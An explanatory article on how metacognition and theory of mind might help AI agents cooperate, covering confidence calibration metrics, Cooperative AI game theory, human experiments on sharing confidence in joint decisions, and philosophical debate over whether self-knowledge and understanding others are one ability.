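# Metacognition, theory of mind and cooperation in multi-agent AI systems

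## What are metacognition and theory of mind, and why might they help agents cooperate?

Metacognition is monitoring one's own knowledge and thinking and using the result to decide what to do next. Theory of mind is the ability to predict or explain what another agent does by attributing beliefs, knowledge and goals to it. Psychologists have long studied both in people. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have taken them up more recently, as AI systems have begun to work alongside one another and people, and some argue that systems with both abilities would cooperate better.

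Suppose a company runs two AI agents, which are AI systems that choose actions as well as words. Most current agents run on a large language model, a program that learns from very large amounts of text. A customer asks the first agent to correct a tax return. This agent writes good letters but usually gets tax rules wrong, while the second handles tax returns reliably. Everyone does best if the first agent delegates the task, which means passing it to the agent more likely to get it right. To do so, the first agent needs to estimate its own chance of success and its partner's, and to have some idea of what its partner doesn't yet know about the customer's request. It would file an incorrect return if it overrated its own ability, and it would gain nothing by delegating to a partner it had overrated.

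Metacognition in this case has two parts, monitoring and control. Monitoring produces the estimate that the return would probably be wrong. Control uses that estimate to choose an action, such as handing the task over, asking a question or checking a source. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on large language models, describes the two as a loop in which each assessment guides the next action. Either part can fail alone. An agent may estimate a low chance of success and continue anyway, or it may have a sensible rule for seeking help but never apply it because it always expects to succeed.

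Self-knowledge is the part of metacognition that concerns what one knows and can do, and the limits of both. The tax case depends mostly on this part. Research on language models often uses "metacognition" loosely, and Liu and colleagues found that the word frequently means little more than a model reviewing and revising its own output. A model can improve a draft on a second pass without being able to usefully estimate which drafts it will get wrong.

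*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal for testing general intelligence, lists metacognition as one of eight basic faculties. It treats social cognition, the handling of social information and social situations, as a composite that draws on several faculties. Its definitions describe what a system accomplishes, whatever the mechanism. By this standard, an agent knows its limits if its estimates of its own performance track its results and it acts on those estimates, whether or not it has inner experience. The paper reports large gaps in existing tests of both metacognition and social cognition.

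An agent's order of theory of mind is the number of layers deep it reasons about another agent's mind. An agent of order 0 ignores the other agent's mind and might expect that agent to repeat its last action. An agent of order 1 models a partner of order 0, an agent of order 2 models a partner of order 1, and so on. In the tax case, a single layer helps a lot, because the first agent only has to represent that its partner knows the tax rules and has not seen the customer's letter.

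### Calibration, discrimination and overconfidence

An agent's confidence is its estimate of the probability that it is right or will succeed. Confidence can be good in two different ways, and an agent can achieve either without the other. For example, two agents might each face 100 tasks and succeed on 50. Agent A states 50% confidence on every task. Agent B states 90% on each task it will solve and 80% on each task it will fail.

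Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the actual rate of success. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, illustrate it with 100 predictions at a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should turn out correct. In symbols, perfect calibration means that

$$P(\text{success} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1.}$$

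Agent A meets this condition exactly. Agent B does not meet it at either confidence level, because it always succeeds when its stated confidence is 90% and never succeeds when it is 80%.

Discrimination is how well an agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures, regardless of how high that confidence is on average. Researchers often measure it by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Agent A has the same confidence for both members of every pair, so its AUROC is 0.5, the level of chance. Agent B has higher confidence for the success in every pair, so its AUROC is 1, the maximum.

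Overconfidence is mean stated confidence minus the success rate. Agent A's is zero. Agent B states 85% on average and succeeds half the time, so it is overconfident by 35 percentage points.

The usual summary of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the subject, describes it as the calibration metric that scientific publications commonly report. To compute it, one sorts the $n$ predictions into $M$ bins by stated confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

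$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$, $\mathrm{acc}(B_m)$ is the fraction of them that are correct, and $\mathrm{conf}(B_m)$ is their mean confidence. Agent A's predictions all fall in one bin, where accuracy equals confidence, so its ECE is 0. Agent B's predictions are split evenly between two bins. The gap between accuracy and confidence is 0.1 in the first (confidence 0.9, accuracy 1) and 0.8 in the second (confidence 0.8, accuracy 0), so its ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.45.

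| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Mean confidence | 50% | 85% |
| Overconfidence | 0 points | 35 points |
| ECE | 0 | 0.45 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |

Agent B's ECE is higher than its overconfidence figure because B errs in both directions. It is underconfident by 10 points on the tasks it solves and overconfident by 80 points on those it fails. These errors partly cancel in the overconfidence figure, while the ECE adds their sizes. However, the ECE does not show whether an agent is overconfident or underconfident, so Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) report both measures in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*.

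ECE also depends on how the bins are chosen, and *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) points out that the original definition leaves this ambiguous. If a single bin covered everything above 50%, it would contain both of agent B's kinds of task. Accuracy in that bin would be 0.5 and mean confidence 0.85, so the ECE would drop to 0.35 even though the agent's behaviour had not changed.

How well these confidence levels guide delegation depends on what the listener already knows. Suppose each agent hands over a task whenever its stated confidence is below 70%, and its partner succeeds on 70% of any tasks it receives. Agent A then hands over all 100 tasks, and the pair completes 70. Agent B's stated confidence never falls below 80%, so it hands over nothing and completes 50. If stated confidence is taken at face value, Agent A, which is perfectly calibrated, is the better colleague.

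Suppose a record of past results shows that agent B always fails when it is 80% confident. With the threshold raised to 85%, B keeps the 50 tasks it will solve and passes the other 50 to its partner, which completes 35 of them, for a total of 85. No change of threshold helps agent A in this way, because its confidence can determine whether to hand over all its tasks or none, but not which ones.

Histogram binning, one of the standard methods that Guo and colleagues review, can correct agent B's confidence. It replaces each stated confidence with the success rate of past predictions in the same bin, so agent B's 90% becomes 100% and its 80% becomes 0%. The method needs earlier cases with known outcomes, and it assumes that new cases come from the same distribution. An agent with a new partner or an unfamiliar kind of work has no such cases. Its partner can only take the number as stated, and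 calibration then matters as much as discrimination. The language models tested so far look more like agent B than agent A, though they separate their successes from their failures much less sharply than agent B does. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) reports that every model tested was overconfident and that most were better than chance at telling their successes from their failures.

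Agents of different skill are hard to compare because confidence can look more or less informative simply as the task gets easier or harder. Psychologists address this with signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how well an observer tells signals from noise. They compute one score, d′, for how well a person performs the task and another, meta-d′, for how well the person's confidence distinguishes correct answers from wrong ones. The ratio meta-d′/d′ measures metacognitive efficiency. A ratio of 1 means that confidence captures all the information that went into the answers, and a lower ratio means that some of it was lost. Liu and colleagues describe several attempts to apply this method to language models. Most of these attempts need constrained answer formats such as multiple choice, so the method is harder to apply to an agent that writes code or negotiates.

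### Common interests and mixed motives

So far both agents have wanted the same thing, but agents' interests often differ, and the benefit of knowing a partner's mind changes with those interests. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), mostly at DeepMind, drew this distinction in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, near the start of the research programme they named Cooperative AI. They noted that many of the best-known results in multi-agent AI came from games such as chess, Go and two-player poker, where one side's gain is the other's loss and cooperation is impossible. They proposed working on situations where agents can improve their joint welfare. Some of these are pure coordination problems, where the agents want the same outcome and only have to fit their actions together. Most are mixed-motive, where the agents gain from cooperating but each may also gain at the others' expense.

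One of their small games shows what theory of mind adds when the players' interests align. Two researchers each choose to work on problem C or problem D. Each cell lists the first researcher's payoff, then the second's.

| | Colleague chooses C | Colleague chooses D |
|---|---|---|
| First researcher chooses C | 1, 1 | −0.1, 0 |
| First researcher chooses D | 0, 0.5 | 1, 0 |

The first researcher is happy with either problem so long as they work together. The colleague prefers C whatever the first researcher chooses. If the first researcher ignores the colleague's preferences and treats both choices as equally likely, C has an expected payoff of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.1) = 0.45 and D has one of 0.5, so D looks slightly better. The colleague chooses C, and the two get 0 and 0.5 respectively when each could have had 1. With one layer of theory of mind and no messages, the first researcher can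 predict that the colleague will choose C, choose it too, and reach the best outcome for both.

In other games, knowing the other player's preferences is not enough to decide what to do. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters do best if both go for the stag, but a hunter who goes for it alone does worse than one who settles for a hare. Each may know that the other would like the stag and still choose the hare, because they are unsure what the other will do. Communication solves this, because if one hunter announces "stag" and the other believes it, the first does best by following through.

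Communication is much less effective when agents' interests partly conflict. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. Either can announce that they will drive straight on, but the other has a reason to pretend not to have heard. If one driver visibly cannot turn, however, that commitment is credible, and the other's best reply is to swerve. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but a player can secure cooperation with a binding promise to cooperate if and only if the other does. Dafoe and colleagues therefore organised their programme around understanding, communication and commitment, and added institutions, the norms and rules that support the other three.

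They also warned that deeper reasoning about other minds can undermine cooperation. Their example is a Prisoner's Dilemma that the players repeat a known number of times. In the last round, cooperating can't influence later rounds, so both players defect. Anyone who foresees this has no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Players who can follow the chain of "I know that you know" through every round defect from the start, while players who can follow only part of it may cooperate for some time.

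### The argument for metacognition

Theory of mind fits easily into this scheme because it is a large part of understanding. The case for metacognition is less direct. *Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2026), an opinion article by psychologists and computer scientists, makes that case through an account of wisdom, meaning the skills people use on problems that calculation cannot settle, for instance because the values at stake have no common scale or because nobody can list the possible outcomes. The article divides these skills into two levels. Object-level strategies, such as rules of thumb, produce candidate answers. Metacognitive strategies manage the object-level ones by seeking the information they need, choosing between them when they conflict, and checking whether the result makes sense.

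One of the article's examples resembles the tax case. Daphne, a world-class cardiologist, consults a junior colleague who knows more about a patient's history. She first recognises that she does not understand the symptoms, which the article calls intellectual humility. She then seeks the colleague's view, considers whether this patient's circumstances limit its relevance, and finally adopts it. She uses metacognition to choose between two conflicting rules of thumb, "trust your judgment" and "trust knowledgeable experts".

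Johnson and colleagues apply the same structure to cooperation, and take understanding, communication and commitment over from the Cooperative AI programme.

- Understanding requires a prediction of what others will do, and so theory of mind. People get there by imagining themselves in the other's place or by reasoning from general assumptions, for instance that the other is rational.
- Communication requires a filter for misleading or irrelevant messages. Even young children keep track of who has been accurate before and who has a conflict of interest.
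- Commitment requires some cost for breaking a promise. Among people the costs include punishment and loss of reputation, and also shame and guilt.

Each of these needs to be managed. When two signs of a speaker's reliability disagree, the listener must decide which to follow. A listener who can't judge an argument needs to notice that. A partner must find out what the other party can do before relying on it. The article singles out this last need for AI, because a system might overestimate what people can do and may not share the emotional life with them that could make its promises credible.

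The article's account of how people understand, filter and commit draws on experimental psychology. The article cites work from 2024 and 2025 for its claim that language models struggle with parts of metacognition, such as admitting ignorance and judging their own capabilities, but newer models have since replaced the ones described there. The conclusion that better metacognition would make AI systems more cooperative is inferred by analogy with people. The article contains no experiments. It proposes ways to train, design and test such systems, and describes some of the engineering ideas as speculative.

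The analogy depends on the middle step, that metacognition helps people cooperate. The article relies in part on *Wise Deliberation Sustains Cooperation* (Grossmann, Brienza and Bobocel, 2017) for this step. Earlier studies had suggested that people become less generous when they stop to think, and *Wise Deliberation Sustains Cooperation* tested whether it matters how they think. In the first of three studies, 634 people recruited online played a public goods game in groups of four. Each received $0.40 and chose how much to put into a common pot, which the experimenters doubled and split equally. The group gains from every contribution, but contributors get back only half of what they put in. A questionnaire measured how wisely each participant had reasoned about a recent conflict with a friend.

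Telling people with low scores to wait at least ten seconds before deciding lowered their contributions, though the effect fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (P = 0.051). People with high scores showed no such drop. In the other two studies, the researchers prompted some participants to take an observer's view, for example by thinking about the decision in the third person. People who took longer to decide gave less when they thought from their own point of view, but not when they took an observer's view.

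The studies provide some support, but it is limited. The effects were small to moderate, and in the third study the enforced delay had no significant direct effect on contributions. Wise reasoners who decided quickly were no more generous than anyone else. Intellectual humility is also only one of five things the questionnaire measures, along with attention to other people's perspectives, openness to change, an outsider's vantage point and the search for compromise. No participant had to judge their own ability or decide whether to pass a task to someone better at it. The studies are therefore much better evidence about how reflection affects generosity than about whether self-knowledge helps partners divide work.

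Part of the difficulty is that Johnson and colleagues have in mind a broad ability that includes balancing interests and weighing points of view that no common standard can rank. Existing tests of metacognition in AI mostly measure the calibration of confidence, which they consider easier to study but too narrow to capture everyday judgment. Good scores on such tests would leave most of their proposal unproven. An agent that is equally confident on tasks it will fail and tasks it will solve has no basis for choosing when to defer, so poor scores would be stronger evidence against the proposal than good scores would be for it.

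## When do two people decide better together by sharing their confidence?

Experiments on joint perception test more directly whether self-knowledge helps partners cooperate, because each partner has to judge their own chance of being right and convey it to the other. In *Optimally interacting minds*, Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010) gave pairs of people a visual task. Both partners saw six striped patches in a ring for 85 milliseconds and, shortly afterwards, six more. One patch in one of the two displays had slightly higher contrast than the others, and each partner privately chose the display they thought contained it. If their choices differed, they talked until they reached a joint decision. In most of the experiments they then learned the correct answer.

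The researchers plotted how often each person chose the second display against the contrast difference between the two, and used the slope of the curve as the measure of sensitivity. The curve is steep for a sensitive observer, who switches abruptly from "first" to "second" as the difference passes zero. The slope for the joint decisions gives the pair's sensitivity. The pair benefits from working together if its curve is steeper than that of its more sensitive member.

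### Two models of what partners share

Let $\Delta$ be the true contrast difference, positive if the target is in the second display. Partner $i$ perceives $x_i$, which is $\Delta$ plus random noise with standard deviation $\sigma_i$, and chooses the second display if $x_i$ is positive. Sensitivity is inversely proportional to $\sigma_i$, and the constant of proportionality doesn't affect the comparisons, so we can write $s_i = 1/\sigma_i$.

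Sorkin and colleagues had proposed a model in which partners convey their signal $x_i$ and its reliability $\sigma_i$ separately. Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2012), in *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition*, compare it with their own model, using the example of two cricket umpires who disagree about whether a bowler's foot crossed the line. If the partners know both quantities, their best joint decision weights each signal by the inverse of its variance and follows the sign of

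$$\frac{x_1}{\sigma_1^2} + \frac{x_2}{\sigma_2^2}.$$

This sum has a mean of $\Delta(s_1^2 + s_2^2)$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}$. Dividing the mean by the standard deviation, and leaving out $\Delta$, gives the pair's sensitivity:

$$s_{\text{pair}} = \sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}$$

Under this formula, a pair's sensitivity is never lower than that of its better member. Researchers use the same formula to describe how one brain combines sight and touch, so if it held for pairs, two people would be exchanging information as faithfully as two senses in one brain.

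Bahrami and colleagues proposed instead that partners share only their confidence, which the model represents by the ratio of signal to noise, $x_i/\sigma_i$. The pair adds the two ratios and follows the sign of the total. Each ratio has a standard deviation of 1, so the total has a mean of $\Delta(s_1 + s_2)$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, and the pair's sensitivity is

$$s_{\text{pair}} = \frac{s_1 + s_2}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

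*Haptic communication optimises joint decisions*, a study of partners who communicate by touch, puts this in a form that makes the consequences easier to see. Divided by the sensitivity of the better member, as in *Haptic communication optimises joint decisions and affords implicit confidence sharing* (2021), the formula becomes

$$\frac{s_{\text{pair}}}{s_{\max}} = \frac{1 + s_{\min}/s_{\max}}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

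Two equally good partners gain about 41% in sensitivity. The gain shrinks as the weaker partner gets worse, and it reaches zero when $s_{\min}/s_{\max} = \sqrt{2} - 1$, or about 0.41. Below that ratio, the pair does worse than its better member alone.

The 2010 paper also considered two simpler models in which partners share only their choices. In these models, they either settle disagreements at random or learn from feedback who is usually right and always follow that person. The table shows what each model predicts for two pairs.

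| What the pair uses | Pair's sensitivity | Partners at 2.0 and 1.0 | Partners at 2.0 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices and a coin flip | $(s_1 + s_2)/2$ | 1.50 | 1.30 |
| Choices and feedback on who is better | $\max(s_1, s_2)$ | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Confidence | $(s_1 + s_2)/\sqrt{2}$ | 2.12 | 1.84 |
| Signal and reliability separately | $\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}$ | 2.24 | 2.09 |

Sharing confidence can cause a loss because a ratio does not show how sensitive the observer is. A ratio of 2 may mean that a sharp observer saw a faint difference or that a poor observer saw what looked like a large one. Suppose one partner has a sensitivity of 2.0 and favours the first display with a ratio of 0.8, while the other has a sensitivity of 0.6 and favours the second with a ratio of 0.9. A pair that adds its ratios chooses the second display. The best rule multiplies each ratio by its owner's sensitivity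 first, which gives 1.6 for the first display and 0.54 for the second, so the pair should choose the first. Even if neither partner is overconfident and both report their ratios with perfect accuracy, the pair can lose because it treats the two reports as equally informative.

*Confidence Sharing*, a study of information flow in animal groups, describes Ernst's suggestion that people might share such a ratio because dividing a measurement by its standard deviation removes the units. So two people who perceive distance differently, or measure it in different units, can still compare how sure they are.

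### Which model fits

In the first experiment, both members of 15 pairs saw identical images, and the weaker partner's sensitivity was always more than half the stronger's. The pairs were significantly more sensitive than their better members. Bahrami and colleagues could therefore reject both models in which partners share only choices, since neither allows a pair to beat its better member. They could not yet tell the other two models apart, because those make almost the same prediction for partners of similar ability.

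The second experiment made the partners unequal. On randomly chosen trials, the researchers secretly added visual noise to one partner's display, to both or to neither. Pairs still benefited when both partners had the same amount of noise. When only one had it, the benefit disappeared, and in most cases where the weaker partner's sensitivity was below 40% of the stronger's, the pair did worse than its better member. The model in which partners separately share signal and reliability overestimated the performance of these unequal pairs. The confidence model fitted all the conditions. It predicts that the pair's relative sensitivity rises linearly with the ratio of its members' sensitivities, with a slope and an intercept of 0.71 each, and the fitted line had a slope of 0.60 and an intercept of 0.74.

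This is good evidence about how well pairs perform, but weaker evidence about what partners communicate to each other. The researchers acknowledge that partners might share signal and reliability separately and then combine them badly, but considered this unlikely because they never saw a pair explicitly discuss the two separately. The second experiment also had only 11 pairs, and judging contrast left no room for argument or explanation. People can sometimes persuade a partner by giving a good reason for their answer, which neither formula represents.

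### Talking, rating and feedback

In 2012, Bahrami and colleagues tested whether unequal pairs do badly because of the way they communicate. They gave each pair a preliminary test and then added noise to the weaker partner's display for the whole experiment. The participants did not know about the noise, but feedback after every trial gave them ample opportunity to notice that one of them was making many more mistakes.

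Fifteen pairs settled their disagreements by talking. Another 15 pairs could not see or speak to each other. Each participant in these pairs moved a marker along a line, to the left to choose the first display or to the right to choose the second. The surer they were, the further they moved it, up to five steps from the centre. When their choices differed, both partners saw both markers, and one of them made the joint decision.

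The pairs that talked did significantly worse than their better members, while the pairs that used markers did about as well as theirs, and the difference between the two groups was significant. An obvious gap in ability therefore did more harm when pairs talked. The researchers suggest that people in conversation assume their partner's opinion is about as reliable as their own, perhaps because they feel obliged to treat others as equals or because the weaker partner wants to contribute. They also mention that markers might make the gap easier to see. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

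Talking was better when the partners were equal. The second 2012 experiment added no noise and compared four conditions, partly with data from the 2010 paper:

- Pairs that only talked gained clearly over their better members.
- Pairs that talked and also used markers gained significantly less than pairs that only talked.
- Pairs that only used markers showed a gain that fell just short of significance (P = 0.064).
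- Pairs that could share nothing but their choices gained nothing.

So adding a channel of communication reduced the benefit. This may be because rating one's own confidence takes effort and interferes with the conversation. Based on the two experiments, Bahrami and colleagues recommend that pairs talk when the weaker partner has at least 60% of the stronger's sensitivity, and use markers otherwise. The 60% figure is tentative because it comes from groups of about 15 pairs of men who already knew each other.

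Two of the 2010 experiments separated the roles of communication and feedback. In one, partners learned the correct answer after every trial but could tell each other only their choices, and pairs did no better than their better member. Partners can learn from feedback who is right more often, but not who had the clearer view on a particular trial. In the other experiment, partners talked freely but never learned the correct answer, and pairs still outperformed their better member.

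Later analysis qualified this second result. Pairs without feedback had no advantage at first but developed one with practice, and by the end they did as well as pairs with feedback. Bahrami and colleagues suggest that a partner's confidence can substitute for feedback. If a usually sincere partner disagrees strongly, a person has probably made a mistake and can learn from it even if nobody confirms it. They note that neither model allows for such learning, because both treat the pair's behaviour as constant over time. Frith (2012) goes further in *The role of metacognition in human social interactions*, arguing that people evolved the ability to report on their own thinking because it improves joint decisions.

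### Giving unequal partners equal weight

The best weight to give a partner's opinion depends on how reliable that partner is. In *Equality bias impairs collective decision-making across cultures*, Mahmoodi and colleagues (2015) estimated how much weight people gave a partner's opinion relative to their own and compared it with the optimum. Participants in Denmark, Iran and China gave the two opinions nearly equal weight regardless of the difference in ability. They did so even when they received explicit feedback about the difference and when they could earn money by making the pair as accurate as possible.

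The bias leads the better partner to give too much weight to the worse one's opinion, and the worse partner to give too little to the better one's, according to *Oxytocin Effect on Collective Decision Making* (2016). Equal weights are harmless when the partners are about equally good, but do more harm as the gap between them grows. Medical Xpress' *Assumptions of equality lead to poorer group decisions* (2015) quotes an example from Bahrami: people who live together weigh every opinion equally when choosing a utility supplier, even though one of them is much better with money. Teams of AI agents can make a similar mistake by averaging expert and non-expert views.

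The review *Making better decisions in groups* (2017) offers two possible reasons for the bias. Treating everyone as equal may avoid conflict and may spread responsibility for a difficult decision. Ability is also hard to judge without previous interactions or immediate feedback, but this difficulty can't fully explain the results of Mahmoodi and colleagues, whose participants had explicit feedback.

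### Following the more confident partner

A simple way to settle a disagreement is to follow whoever is more confident. How well this works depends on the partners' discrimination. In a choice between two options, partners who disagree cannot both be wrong. If they have the same accuracy $p$, make errors independently and use the confidence scale in the same way, the chance that the correct partner is the more confident one equals their AUROC, here written $A$. Counting the trials on which both are right and the disagreements that they resolve correctly, the pair's accuracy is

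$$p^2 + 2p(1-p)A.$$

If each partner is right 70% of the time, the pair's accuracy is 70% when $A$ is 0.5, 78% when $A$ is 0.7, and 91% when $A$ is 1. Partners whose confidence is uninformative gain nothing from sharing it, even if they are perfectly calibrated.

Koriat applied this rule to people who had done a perceptual task alone, grouping them into virtual pairs and selecting the more confident member's answer on each trial (abstract quoted in Bownds, 2012). The pairs did better than their individual members, so some of the benefit that earlier studies had found does not require interaction. *Does interaction matter* (2014) compared the rule with real discussion and found it just as accurate for partners of nearly equal reliability. For unequal partners, discussion was more accurate, because people took into account how credible each other's confidence was. Even with equality bias, people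 evidently use some of what they know about a partner's reliability, though less than they should.

Koriat also found that on trials where most participants were wrong, following the more confident member gave worse results than the better individual achieved alone. Koriat argues that confidence tracks how widely people share an answer, whether or not it is correct. Many people feel sure that Sydney is the capital of Australia, for example, and someone who answers "Canberra" may be less sure. On questions like this, AUROC falls below 0.5. If each partner is right 40% of the time and $A$ is 0.4, the formula gives the pair an accuracy of only about 35%. Partners who usually benefit from sharing confidence can therefore do worse on such questions, and they may be unable to recognise them from how confident they feel.

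The rule also requires the partners to mean the same thing by the same level of confidence. Suppose two people are each right 70% of the time, but one habitually states about 90% confidence and the other about 60%. The pair will nearly always follow the first and waste what the second knows. People reduce this problem by confidence matching, which means moving their stated confidence closer to their partner's. *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* (2026) describes matching as a heuristic partners use to negotiate how much influence each has. It also cites an earlier finding that pairs gained more accuracy when their language for confidence became more alike. Similarly, in the marker experiments, confidence ratings converged over time among equal partners who used only markers, and by the last third of the trials the pairs with the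 closest ratings tended to gain the most.

Matching confidence is harmful when partners differ in ability. Suppose one is right 80% of the time and the other 60%, and each always states that level of confidence. The pair follows the better partner on every disagreement and is right 80% of the time. If they both move to 70%, they can no longer use confidence to decide whom to follow, so they have to settle disagreements at random and their accuracy falls to 70%. The better partner is now underconfident by 10 points and the other overconfident by 10, so the pair's average confidence still equals its members' average accuracy, and comparing the two averages would not reveal the problem.

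People may match a partner's stated confidence without changing their private confidence. *Normative and Informational Confidence Matching* used how much further information participants sought as a sign of their private confidence. Without feedback, participants matched their partner's stated confidence and changed how much information they sought accordingly, which suggests they had learned something from the partner. When they had feedback and had to follow a rule for joint decisions, they still matched their partner's stated confidence but sought as much information as before. Matching here seems to have been a social convention, and the partner received a less accurate report than the speaker could have given.

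### Metacognitive ability and group gain

The confidence-sharing model assumes that both partners know how likely they are to be right. People differ in this ability, and Pescetelli, Rees and Bahrami (2016), in *The Perceptual and Social Components of Metacognition*, tested whether the differences affect joint decisions. People who are better at a task also tend to be better at judging their own answers, which makes the two abilities hard to separate. The researchers therefore adjusted the contrast of the target for each of 32 participants until everyone was right about 71% of the time. This also meant that partners could not judge each other's reliability by counting errors.

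Participants expressed confidence by betting between 20 pence and £1 on their own answer, then discussed the trial with their partner and placed a joint bet. The researchers calculated AUROC from the individual bets and averaged it within each pair. Pairs with a higher average gained more accuracy from working together, with a correlation of 0.59. Since everyone was about equally accurate, this can't simply reflect differences in skill. But the study included only 16 pairs, all of them male, and some other quality that helps people both judge themselves and discuss a problem could have produced the correlation.

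The size of a participant's individual bet predicted their influence on the joint bet in that trial, but the partner with better metacognition did not have more influence. Total earnings, which depended on how well a participant's bets distinguished right answers from wrong ones, did not increase influence, and higher earners' influence declined slightly over the experiment. Participants never saw a running total of each other's earnings, but they saw the results of individual bets on most trials. They could have noticed whose large bets usually paid off, but apparently did not use this information.

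Pairs still combined their confidence in a fairly sophisticated way. Their joint bets resembled the sum of the two individual bets, with a bet on the opposite answer counting as negative, so agreement raised the joint bet and disagreement lowered it. The pairs would have earned more by betting the maximum every time, but those bets would not have shown how sure they were. Because the pairs combined their bets this way, their joint bets separated right decisions from wrong ones about as well as the bets of the member with better metacognition.

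### Learning from advisers with different strengths

In conversation, accuracy, confidence and social pressure are hard to separate. Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (*Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, 2026) avoided this problem by pairing people with openly artificial advisers. The 89 participants, split between two experiments, each estimated the direction a cloud of dots was moving and rated their confidence as a percentage. They then saw an adviser's estimate and confidence, made a final estimate and learned the true direction. An estimate counted as accurate if it was within 10 degrees of the truth.

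Every participant worked with seven advisers in turn. The researchers built each adviser from the participant's own results, changing at most one of three qualities. One adviser was 20 percentage points more accurate than the participant, and another was 20 points less accurate. Two more were 20 points above and below the participant's average confidence. Another two differed in metacognitive sensitivity, a form of discrimination that the researchers measured as the correlation between confidence and accuracy. This correlation was about 0.7 for one adviser and zero for the other. The seventh adviser had the same accuracy, average confidence and discrimination as the participant.

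A Bayesian model calculated the best final estimate on each trial from the information the participant had, including evidence from past trials about both parties. The table shows how far participants' final accuracy fell below the model's in the first experiment.

| Adviser | Shortfall in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| More accurate | 12 |
| High discrimination | 8 |
| Same as the participant | 4 |
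| Less confident | 4 |
| More confident | 3 (not significant) |
| Less accurate | 1 (not significant) |
| No discrimination | 0 |

Advice raised accuracy overall, from 42% to 51%. It helped most when the adviser was more accurate (16 points) or had high discrimination (11 points), but participants also wasted the most help from these advisers. With the more accurate adviser, they would have done better by copying its answers. Discrimination didn't affect how often an adviser was right, but it was valuable because participants could better judge when to follow the advice.

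On average, participants moved 36% of the way from their own estimate towards the adviser's. Moving halfway would have been about right, since the advisers were on average as accurate as the participants. Participants gave more weight to more accurate advisers, but the increase was far smaller than it should have been according to the model. They also gave more weight to advisers with higher average confidence, whether or not those advisers were more accurate. On individual trials they responded too little to changes in the adviser's confidence, and this shortfall was more than seven times as large as the shortfall for changes in their own confidence.

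This tendency to favour one's own opinion seems to conflict with equality bias, but the situations differ. A pair has to agree on a joint answer with another person present, while Zonca's participants could privately disregard a machine. In both cases, people adjust too little for differences in competence. Politeness and fear of conflict may make this worse in human pairs, but they can't fully explain it, because people adjusted too little even when there was nobody to offend.

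The second experiment tested whether people used advice poorly only because they lacked information. Before each set of trials, participants saw their own and the adviser's accuracy and average confidence, and a chart of how well each one's confidence separated accurate answers from inaccurate ones. They now noticed when advisers differed in this last ability, which they had not reliably done in the first experiment. However, their overall use of advice was not significantly closer to the optimum. They responded somewhat better when the adviser was more confident than they were, and their overconfidence fell from 23 points to 16, but even with this information they gave too little weight to better advisers.

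People who judged their own answers better also used advice better. Participants whose confidence distinguished well between their accurate and inaccurate estimates came closer to the Bayesian optimum for using advice, even after Zonca and colleagues controlled for accuracy on the task. Overconfident participants discounted advice more heavily and made particularly poor use of the adviser's confidence. The third of participants closest to the optimum gained 13 points of accuracy on average, while the third furthest from it gained between 0 and 2 points with most advisers. The experiments compared people and did not train anyone to judge themselves better, so a more general skill at handling uncertain information could explain both abilities.

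## Is knowing oneself the same ability as understanding others?

In the experiments by Zonca and colleagues, people who judged their own answers well also made better use of an adviser's answers. That would make sense if people judged themselves and others with the same ability, but philosophers and psychologists disagree about whether they do. If there is one ability, a cooperative AI agent that learns to model its partners may also learn its own limits. If there are two, an agent could be good at one and poor at the other, and developers would have to train and test them separately.

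### Reading oneself and simulating others

Carruthers (2009), in *How we know our own minds*, argues that people know their own beliefs, desires and decisions by turning their theory of mind on themselves. Carruthers (2011), in *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive*, adds that theory of mind can use only sensory information. On this account, people understand others by interpreting what they say and do. To understand themselves, people can also interpret their own inner speech and mental images. They rarely notice that they are interpreting, because theory of mind includes a simplifying rule that anyone who thinks they are in a mental state is in it. When people apply this rule to themselves, they accept their first interpretation without doubting it.

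Carruthers relies mainly on cases where people are wrong about their own attitudes. In a typical experiment, students who oppose higher tuition fees write an essay in favour of them. Afterwards they report weaker opposition, but only if the experimenter led them to believe they had freely chosen to write it. The essays are usually no better argued when students believe this, so they have probably not persuaded themselves. Carruthers suggests that they interpret their own behaviour as freely doing something bad, feel uncomfortable, and choose the answer that relieves the discomfort. If they had direct access to their real opinion, they would know they were lying and should feel worse. Frith describes a similar error in people who chose between two jams and then tasted their choice again. When the experimenters secretly gave them the jam they had rejected, people failed to notice more than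 half the time and explained why they had preferred it.

One philosopher replied to Carruthers's essay that such errors show only that self-knowledge is fallible, not that people are as bad at knowing their own thoughts as other people's. The reply also raised a problem about inner speech. To conclude that I believe something because I silently said it, I need to know that I usually believe what I silently say, and it is hard to see how I could have checked this without some direct access to my beliefs. The essay and jam experiments test whether people know their opinions and reasons, but partners who share a task mostly need a different kind of self-knowledge, namely how likely they are to be right.

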